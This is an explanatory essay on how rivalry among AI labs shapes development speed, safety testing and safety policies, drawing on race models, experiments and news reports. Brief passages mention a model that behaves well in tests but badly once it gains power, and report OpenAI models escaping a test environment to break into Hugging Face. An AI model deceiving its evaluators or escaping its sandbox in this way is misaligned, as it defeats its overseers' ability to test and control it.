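The expected loss of 80 appears on both sides of the firm's comparison, so it cancels out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same point about investment under uncertainty. Firms usually do well to wait before starting an expensive, irreversible project that may fail. The fear of coming second makes waiting less attractive, and the risk of a shared catastrophe doesn't offset this, because the catastrophe would also hit the firms that waited. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe while spending billions on the technology.

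Trust would help these two firms more than it helps players in a prisoner's dilemma. If each were sure the other would stay out, both would stay out, because 0 is better than −20. With the figures above, a firm should race only if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to race. Trust is harder to maintain among many firms. If each of nine rivals independently has only a 6% chance of racing, the chance that at least one does is 43%.

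### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Neither model has a calendar, so neither can give a number of months. Gan follows three labs through what he calls the takeoff period. It begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three equations describe it:

- Progress: d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)
- Safety learning: d*S*/d*t* = 0.086
- Danger: λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × exp(−*S*)

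*F* is capability, which goes from 0 to 1 over the takeoff period. *K* is a lab's computing power, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the share the lab uses to make AI more capable. Because of the square root, a lab needs four times the research computing to progress twice as fast. The factor φ grows tenfold over the period because AI gets better at AI research as it improves.

Safety knowledge, *S*, grows by 0.086 a month if each lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety. Over a year, that adds 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the danger at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. The danger in a given month, λ, has two sources. Having a model of a certain capability in use carries the risk *h*, and training a stronger one, whose properties nobody knows yet, carries the risk *k* for each step of progress. The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of λ over the whole period,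 and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*).

Delay therefore lets the labs learn more about safety before they reach each level of capability, but it also exposes them for longer to the danger of the models they already have. Because computing power keeps growing, cutting research delays progress only partly in proportion to the cut. A lab that reduces its research share from 50% to 25% finishes in 22 months instead of 18.

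How long would the labs choose to wait? If one rule bound all three and they chose it to maximise their joint value, they would accept another month of delay whenever it reduced *H* by at least 0.0025. That equals the interest they would lose by waiting a month, at 3% a year. A racing lab would accept the month only if it reduced *H* by 0.083, which is 33 times as much. The difference has two parts:

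- The hazard externality adds 0.005. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, so a lab that slows down gets only a third of the benefit to the group. To make up for its lost interest, the total benefit has to be three times as large.
- The contest for the prize adds 0.075. A lab that waits a month alone becomes less likely to end up as the commercial leader. Gan assumes that the leader's prize makes up half the industry's final value, and that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

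The table shows the results. The 37 months in the second row follows from the progress equation.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |
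| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

A research share of 0.06% is close to a halt, but the labs still finish in under six years because their computing power grows so much. The danger falls further, to 4.1%, if the common rule also requires every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety. Without a limit on speed, the same safety requirement leaves the danger at 53.6%, partly because the labs also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, leaving no computing power for customers.

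Which of the two forces matters more depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between 75% and 5.8%, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, since a lab that bears a third of the danger is three times as willing to take risks for the prize. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap, averaged over the two orders, and the hazard externality accounts for the remaining 56%.

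The number of labs has a large effect. Two labs would each use 11% of their computing power for research and take 28 months to finish, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four or five labs would use as much as they could, finish in under 15 months and face an 81% chance. These figures apply if each lab brings its own computing power and extra labs don't make the industry as a whole more dangerous at a given speed. If each extra lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down when others join, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

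One lab's restraint achieves little. If one of the three labs adopts the common rule's pace alone, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that convincingly commits to going slowly has more influence on its competitors, which slow down too. In Gan's model, the other labs' reaction depends on the size of the prize compared with everything else the labs own. When the prize is relatively small, a little restraint by one lab makes the others go faster.

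If all labs publish their research completely and immediately, they slow to the same pace as under a common rule, even though each can build on the others' discoveries. Publication ends the contest for the lead and removes the hazard externality. When one lab does more research, every lab moves forward a little, so the whole group shares both the added danger and the time saved. The lab therefore weighs the danger against the time saved as the group would, and chooses the same pace.

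Real releases fall short of this, and the model leaves out the possibility that foreign labs could also use the findings. It also assumes that three labs pooling their results advance no faster than one lab alone, so avoiding duplicated work brings no gain in the model.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan presents the figures as an illustration, and several of the most striking ones are inputs to his model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supplied the 18 months and the 75% as judgements in a worked example. It also judged that strict regulation would reduce the danger to 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause, which determines how much each month of work improves safety in the model. He assumed that racing labs use 50% of their computing power for research, then adjusted the strength of the contest until that became their best choice. The model therefore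 shows how much the prize must matter to labs if they race this fast, but it does not predict that they will.

No contest, however strong, makes 50% the labs' best choice if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the danger at full speed is below about 12%. The AI Futures Project's own median forecasts of the takeoff period range from 9 to 18 months, so the calibration fails over nearly half of that range. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the danger have been 5% to 10%, though these are not estimates for a rapid takeoff, which would presumably be more dangerous.

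When the calibration fails, the labs may still race. With a short takeoff and the same contest as before, they race at the maximum of 95%. When the danger is low, lost interest and the hazard externality push them past 50% even without a contest.

The model's most important assumption is that more time for safety research makes AI safer. If the research taught the labs nothing, delay would only prolong their exposure to risk, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. If the research were three-quarters as productive as assumed, racing labs would go at full speed and face an 89% chance of catastrophe. People who disagree about pacing often disagree about how much safety research can achieve, and the model cannot settle that question.

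The labs in the model also care only about their value at the end of the takeoff period. They ignore the revenue they could earn before then, what customers would gain from having better AI sooner and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe. A 69-month pace is therefore best for the three companies, but could be too slow or too fast for everyone else. Each lab also chooses one research share and keeps it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms respond to each other over time, and they don't race forever if the danger is great enough.

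### Experiments with people and language models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether real people behave like the firms in these models. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned 1.4 points more whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

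Each unsafe choice added to a player's risk of losing everything, which applied only if the player won or tied. For a player who always chose the unsafe option, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who chose it half the time faced half that risk.

Even with the 90% maximum, a player can gain by making one unsafe choice. In a nine-round race, two players who always play safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the whole prize, with a 10% chance of losing it, and can expect 99 points.

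Both predictions that the researchers had registered in advance failed. People chose the unsafe option as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and those who had taken bigger risks in a separate gambling task were no more likely to choose it. People did choose the unsafe option more often in a group that the researchers added later, where the maximum risk was 10%.

The other findings come from looking through the data afterwards. The clearest is that players copied their rivals. A player's odds of making an unsafe choice more than doubled if the opponent had just made one. The evidence for the effect in the study's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out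 first-round choices. For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

The experiment suggests that unsafe behaviour spreads from one competitor to another. It cannot show that competition makes people reckless, because everyone in it had a rival. It also did not include risks to others, since only the player who took a risk could suffer from it.

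*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. People differed from one another much more than repeated runs of most models did.

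These rates are weak evidence of how cautious the models are, because a model can give a valid answer without keeping track of the game. When Pham and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last than when it was leading, as the falling-behind idea predicts. The pattern reversed when the prompt gave the model certain personalities.

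### Protein structures and the 737 MAX

Better evidence of a trade-off between speed and quality comes from biology. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Taking longer improves the work but raises the risk that someone else will publish first. The most promising proteins attract the most competitors, so Hill and Stein predicted that scientists would rush the structures that matter most.

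Science rarely allows a test like this, because quality is hard to measure and nobody knows who is working on what. Protein research is an exception, Clancy explains in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*. Scientists deposit their structures in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, with standard measures of resolution and of how well the structure fits the data. They also report when they took their sample to a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays, so researchers can count how many teams were working on the same protein at once.

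As predicted, structures with more potential drew more competition, and scientists finished them faster and at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first. If important proteins were simply harder to work out, those scientists would have been affected just as much. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures added since the database opened in 1971 would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

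This is good evidence that racing for priority lowers quality, and that some of the harm falls on others, such as researchers who later rely on a poor structure. But a poor structure is not dangerous in the way an aircraft can be, and other scientists can redo it.

Boeing's 737 MAX is a case where people died. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul aircraft with more efficient engines. American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered Airbus aircraft the following July. Within weeks Boeing dropped the idea of designing a new aircraft and decided to put new engines on the 737 instead. The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically, based on data from a single sensor. It also worked hard to spare airlines the expense of new simulator training, and promised Southwest Airlines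 $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed it.

Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with the A320neo had contributed to the crashes. It also blamed Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, its concealment of information, and a regulator that had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. The crashes had so many causes that this case alone cannot show how much competition mattered. Airbus was under pressure from the same rivalry and had no comparable disaster with the A320neo, though the original A320 design had more room for larger engines.

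### When safety pays

The 737 MAX also supports the opposite argument. US regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion, and Airbus pulled further ahead. A slower and more careful design would have been far cheaper. If companies foresee this, competition should make them more careful, because unreliable products sell badly and accidents cause longer delays than precautions do.

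Much of the work on AI safety also makes AI more useful. A business will not let an AI model run its accounts if the model sometimes invents figures or deletes files. A model that follows instructions closely is easier to sell and easier to control. If enough customers avoid careless AI companies, the companies are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. According to UChicago Harris, the model of competition by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also suggests that when there are few firms, giving them more resources can let them spend more on both safety and speed.

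However, the market rewards only the safety that buyers notice. Boeing's mistakes directly harmed airlines and passengers, and investigators could trace the crashes to a particular piece of software. If an AI model helps a customer make a weapon, the customer is satisfied and the harm falls on other people. A model that behaves well in every test but badly once it has real power would sell well until it gained that power. A company also cannot lose more than it is worth, so the risk of causing damage beyond that amount does not make it more careful.

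Better safety methods may lead companies to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to the same speed. But racing labs respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. With larger improvements in safety research, this response cancels up to a third of the benefit.

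## How rivalry has affected the pace of AI so far

Rivalry has led companies to release AI models sooner, by a few weeks or months in the best-documented cases. It also helps explain why several of the leading developers exist. It is much harder to show that rivalry has made the best models improve faster, because more money, more chips and new techniques arrived in the same years.

### Companies founded in reaction to a rival

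Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in January 2014 for roughly $500 million (Goldman, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*, 2025). In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the laboratory the two men founded with others that December. The founders said publicly that they wanted to benefit humanity without having to earn a return, but within months Musk was privately urging them to raise their pay offers or lose to DeepMind.

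Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and, in May 2021, announced Anthropic. The announcement described research into reliable and steerable AI and did not present the company as OpenAI's competitor. Dario Amodei later said the group had wanted more work on safety as models grew. Anthropic's commercial aims were clearer by 2023, when TechCrunch reported that it was telling investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead to catch.

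Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. In April he told Fox News that he was starting late but would offer a third option besides OpenAI and Google. When he presented the company in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but did not think a pause was realistic.

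Altman and Musk both reasoned that AI was coming anyway and that a different developer should build it. Each time someone acts on this reasoning, they add another competitor. New laboratories hired many of their researchers from existing ones, so the industry's total effort grew more slowly than the number of companies. But the new laboratories also attracted money that might not otherwise have gone into AI, such as the $10 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI in January 2023. Nobody knows what these researchers would have built if they had all stayed at Google.

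### Code reds

OpenAI released ChatGPT in a hurry on 30 November 2022. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI's managers had ordered a chatbot about two weeks before the release, partly because they feared a rival would release one first.

Google's managers responded to ChatGPT by declaring a "code red". Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times in December 2022 that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had moved staff from research and from Trust and Safety, the department that deals with abuse of Google's services, onto new AI products until a conference expected in May. A slide presentation described in a January 2023 article, also carried by the Deccan Herald, listed plans for more than 20 new products that year and a search engine with chatbot features. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 (Fortune, 2023), 68 days after ChatGPT appeared.

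In 2025, Pichai said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot, Bard, a few months later, because the product still had a lot of problems. His estimate is unusually good evidence because he made the decision, though it also makes Google look careful. It applies to the chatbot's release, not the technology behind it, since Bard ran on LaMDA, a language model Google already had.

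Google also had a commercial reason to wait. Grant and Metz quoted a concern that people who get a perfect answer from a search engine will not click on any ads. This is the replacement effect described earlier. OpenAI had no search advertising to lose, and once it had released ChatGPT, Google had less to lose by releasing its own chatbot.

The roles reversed three years later, when Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November 2025 and Altman declared OpenAI's own code red in a memo to staff on 1 December. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) described a "surge" to improve ChatGPT that delayed work on advertising and autonomous agents. Fortune (2025) quoted Altman's general view of competition, "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen," and reported that OpenAI expected the effort to last eight weeks.

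Accounts differ on whether the code red brought OpenAI's next model forward. According to 9to5Mac, The Verge reported that GPT-5.2 would come out on 9 December, sooner than expected. It came out on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1, which had followed GPT-5 by 97 days. Some employees had reportedly asked for a later date, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. But Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the code red had set the date. She said it had helped with a release that had been in the works for a while, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025). Customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a working version before Altman wrote his memo.

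Both accounts can be true if OpenAI had a nearly finished model and released it somewhat early, in which case the effect on pace would be small. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, releasing a model two weeks early puts the public about half a point ahead, and the gain disappears unless later models also come early. The code red also took people off other work. Keegan, in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had paused work on its Sora video app and on its effort to build human-level general AI. OpenAI has declared code red multiple times, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company used such declarations to focus staff on one goal.

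On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex at almost the same time. TechCrunch reported that both companies had planned to launch at the same hour and that Anthropic had moved its launch 15 minutes earlier. This rivalry over timing between the two leading companies had no effect on what their models could do.

When two companies release models close together, the timing is weak evidence that one reacted to the other, unless someone reports the original release plan. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 17 November. But a new model takes the record every 53 days on average, so another would follow within eight days about one time in seven even if the companies ignored each other.

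### Less time for testing

A company hurrying to keep up with rivals can shorten its safety tests. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, compared with months for earlier models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said they had six months, and that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months in. Some testers of the reasoning model o3 had less than a week. People familiar with the matter blamed competition for the shorter tests. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient.

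Outside testers described the same trend in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* in July 2026. Some said they now had days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. Several testers also often had to share one connection to a model, with capped usage, and larger tests had become very expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, wanted to check whether models could exploit unpublished software flaws. Buying the details of a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

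Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, attributed the short deadlines and limited access to the voluntary nature of the testing, which means testers have to stay on good terms with the companies. If Chan is right, a company without competitors might also give testers too little time, because nothing obliges it to give them more. With competitors, a company falls further behind with each extra week of testing. At the pace of recent years, three new record-setting models would typically appear during a six-month test like GPT-4's, and the tested model would be out of date before it went on sale.

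These accounts come from a few people, many of them anonymous, and no developer publishes how many days it allows for testing. More time before release would also not have prevented that summer's most serious incident, in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, another testing organisation, argued for testing models during training, because a dangerous model could do harm before its release.

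### Permission to match a careless rival

Several companies take competitors into account in their safety policies, which set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards the company would then add. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) studied the thirteen policies published by October 2025 in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. At least six policies provided, explicitly or implicitly, for comparing a model's risk with that of competitors' models.

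OpenAI's clause was the most detailed. It allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if it could "rigorously confirm" that another developer had released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI would do so only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share evidence that they were.

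Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 policy that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures. It reasoned that it would then be adding little to the total risk. It promised that if it lowered the safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The 2023 version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments.

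The other four companies were vaguer. Google DeepMind wrote that some protections are worth much less to society unless the whole industry adopts them. Meta counted a model as critically dangerous only if a particular catastrophe would not happen without it. Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with tools already available, which could include competitors' models.

The argument for such clauses is that a lock on one door achieves little if the next door is open. Williams and colleagues examined when this holds. Suppose a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon, and a rival's unprotected model can already give it. Removing the protections from a second, equally capable model adds no danger only if

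- the terrorist knows that the rival's model can help,
- switching to that model is easy, and
- using the two models together gives no more help than using one.

They thought the first two conditions were questionable and the third was unlikely to hold. A terrorist may use the best-known model or one already at hand, and may combine two models with different strengths to get help that neither could provide alone.

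The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a model gives harmful medical advice, the damage grows with the number of people who use it, so a second careless company adds to the damage by harming its own users. The risk also grows with each model that might escape human control. If each unsafe model has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 2% with two models and 4.9% with five. The models might also make one another more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code.

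A company must also judge its rival correctly. Developers are often unsure whether their own models have passed a threshold, and they know less about other companies' models and safeguards. Random errors matter less than biased ones, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to overrate its rival's model and underrate the rival's safeguards.

Even accurate judgements could let the least careful company set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits this risk. If two companies both kept this promise, they could not take turns undercutting each other, but both could still lower their protections almost to the level of a third company's. Small reductions could also add up without anyone noticing. The law might discourage some of this. Williams and colleagues compare the companies to several asbestos mines that all fail to protect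 the same worker. Some courts would hold each mine liable, even if the worker would have fallen ill anyway.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed from its policy a promise, in place since 2023, not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The promise had implied that Anthropic would stop developing such models if its safeguards were inadequate. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that he did not think it made sense for Anthropic to bind itself "if competitors are blazing ahead".

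The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes pausing AI development as a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic (2026) gave reasons other than competition when it announced the change. It wrote that its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments had been slow to act, and that some of the protections it had envisaged for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers was not currently possible. A company with no rivals would have faced most of these problems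 too.

The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay in some circumstances, which depend on its competitors. The main ones concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or help double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
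| All competitors at that level have strong safety measures | Delay until its own are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No specific commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the other three. It also describes the situation where the race models predict the greatest danger, when two developers are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments do not cover, but it keeps that decision for itself.

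Under its old Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic started from strict future safeguards and could relax them if competitors were lax. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, criticised this change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy's competitor clause would have let it avoid doing so. Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place, and it began publishing regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. Williams and Freund's main remaining worry is that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return.

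Anthropic's statement is the most direct by a leading developer that competition changed a safety commitment. It is not evidence that Anthropic went faster as a result, since Anthropic had never paused under the old policy. Companies also have a reason to blame rivals for decisions that help their own business. Still, the collective action problem Anthropic describes is real.

### Other reasons for the pace

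Much of the progress would probably have happened with less competition. Chips keep improving, and in 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year. If companies had kept their budgets level, the capacity they add each quarter would have grown about 1.3-fold a year. It has actually grown about 2.5-fold a year, mostly because spending has nearly doubled each year.

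Companies spend some of that money to meet customer demand and some because they fear losing to a rival. Pichai told investors in July 2024 that investing too little was a much greater risk than investing too much. Because rivalry drives some of the spending, its effect on the pace of AI is hard to isolate. A researcher who tried to measure that effect by comparing years with equal spending would leave out the extra spending that competition had caused, and so would underestimate it.

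Using AI to write research code would speed up a company even if it had no rivals, and so would a new technique such as reasoning models, which appeared in September 2024 as progress on Epoch AI's index sped up. Rivalry was already intense before then, yet GPT-4 held the record for almost a year from March 2023, while Google was recovering from its code red and Anthropic and xAI were building competing models. These companies were catching up, which does not raise the record. If competitive pressure alone determined the pace at the frontier, progress should have been fast in the year after ChatGPT's release.

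### The lull of August 2026

In the summer of 2026, the leading AI companies appeared to slow down. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry in August to a motor race under a caution flag. He suggested that the companies might have been frightened by what their newest models could do, or short of computing power. They might also have wanted to control their spending before going public, or to keep newcomers out. The White House was preparing to examine the most capable models before release, which gave the companies another reason to wait.

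The lull was confined to the top of the field. Five of the ten main developers (Alibaba, Meta, xAI, Google and DeepSeek) released their best model to date in the first half of August. Siegler wrote on 19 August, only 71 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 appeared. If records came at random at their usual average rate, about a quarter of the gaps between them would be longer than that. Release dates alone therefore give little reason to think that anything unusual was happening.

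OpenAI's own account is better evidence. On 7 August it told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Its safety policy therefore required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

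OpenAI reported that the precautions were very costly and delayed its research. It estimated that automated monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had never before paused part of its development for safety reasons. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did have critical abilities and needed stronger safeguards before release.

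OpenAI did all this while Anthropic, a close rival, was not pausing. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so both had reason to avoid looking slow. Competition therefore does not always prevent a delay, and it may have encouraged this one. Companies also compete for researchers, and Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the delay. But he expected the length and thoroughness of such efforts to depend partly on market pressure.

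Anthropic has held models back too. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and used it for safety research instead of selling it. In March 2023 it said it was releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A rival's progress ended the delay, much as ChatGPT ended Google's. According to Axios, in April 2026 Anthropic again had a model that it had not released to the public, Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit hidden security flaws in widely used software.

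Such delays also make release dates a less reliable guide to the pace of AI development. *AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026) reported in November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. Capabilities may therefore be advancing inside the companies while public releases slow.

### What would separate rivalry from the rest

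Nobody can observe the same company, with the same chips and techniques, both with and without a close rival, but internal schedules would allow a similar comparison. A researcher could check how far a company's planned release dates moved after a rival surprised it, and compare that with periods without a surprise. Testing time and computing budgets from the same weeks would show whether the company had cut its precautions, taken people off other projects or done more research.

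The most useful events for studying rivalry's effect would be surprises unrelated to general progress in AI. When Google releases a strong model, it may have benefited from a new technique that OpenAI was about to use anyway, in which case both companies would speed up even if neither was watching the other. But a lawsuit, a failed data centre or a security breach at one company changes that company's position without making AI research easier for its rivals.

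OpenAI's pause was partly an event of this kind, since the Hugging Face break-in helped to cause it. If rivalry drives the pace, Anthropic and Google should have changed speed once they learned that OpenAI had slowed. Whether they would speed up or slow down is uncertain even in theory, since in Gan's model the other laboratories may do either, depending on the size of the prize. The incident also alarmed the whole industry, so a general slowdown could reflect shared fear instead of weaker competition. To tell these two causes apart, a researcher would need to know how much computing power each company used for training before and after 18 August, and how its release plans changed.

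## How rivalry affects what AI companies work on

Rivalry gives AI companies a reason to pursue the same few projects, especially those with quick returns, and to keep their methods secret. It can also lead them to copy each other's safety practices. But governments and researchers prompted much of the documented copying, and companies later weakened some of the copied practices.

### Two firms and two projects

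Suppose two firms each choose one of two research projects. Solving the first is worth 100 and solving the second is worth 60. A firm working alone on either project has a 50% chance of solving it. If both work on the same project, there is a 75% chance that somebody solves it, and each firm is equally likely to win the whole reward.

| | Firm A expects | Firm B expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
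| Both work on the first project | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 |
| A works on the first, B on the second | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Both work on the second project | 22.5 | 22.5 | 45 |

The firms produce the most in total when they work on different projects, and a single company that owned both would assign them that way. But B prefers to join A on the first project, where its expected payoff is 37.5 instead of 30. Joining raises the expected value of that project by only 25, and the other 12.5 of B's payoff is A's loss. This is business stealing again, but here it affects which project B chooses instead of how fast B works. Both firms wastefully choose the first project whenever the second is worth between 50 and 75.

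Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, extend this reasoning to a fixed number of researchers divided among many projects. In a standard patent-race model, too many researchers work on the projects with the highest expected returns and too few on the rest. In one rough calculation, the best division of researchers would produce up to about 20% more value than the market's division does.

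The loss can be much larger when researchers move on to new problems, because each time one team wins, the others bear the cost of switching. Firms also hurry too much, because each expects a rival to solve a valuable problem by next year, even though the problem would still be valuable then if nobody had solved it. Patents do not help, because they reward whoever solves a problem but give nobody ownership of it beforehand. The argument assumes that teams working on the same problem duplicate some effort. If two teams were more than twice as likely to succeed as one, crowding would not be wasteful.

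Firms may also choose a project because it is quick. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, found that firms race towards easy but less valuable projects, and that they work on difficult inventions when they can keep a larger share of the value. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, illustrate the race towards easy projects with a hypothetical epidemic. A vaccine is worth 10 and a drug is worth 6, but whichever comes second is worth only half as much because the first has already reduced the need for it. The total value is therefore 13 if the vaccine is invented first and 11 if the drug is.

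Suppose the drug takes half as long to develop, delay doesn't reduce the value of either invention, and after the first invention every firm has an equal chance at the second. If two firms are both working on the vaccine, each has an expected payoff of 6.5, and switching to the drug would lower a firm's payoff to about 6.2. With four firms, each expects 3.25 from the vaccine but 3.35 from switching. The more rivals a firm has, the smaller its chance of making the second invention, so it cares more about making the first, whichever that is.

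Bryan and colleagues looked for this pattern in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic, before governments offered large subsidies. Vaccines made up 46% of the treatments that companies started developing before 11 March 2020, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and 19% of those they started afterwards. Many of the companies that started later had little experience with vaccines, but the share of experienced companies choosing vaccines also fell, from 76% to 51%. The economists estimate that 74% more companies would have worked on vaccines if someone had assigned companies to projects to maximise the benefit to society.

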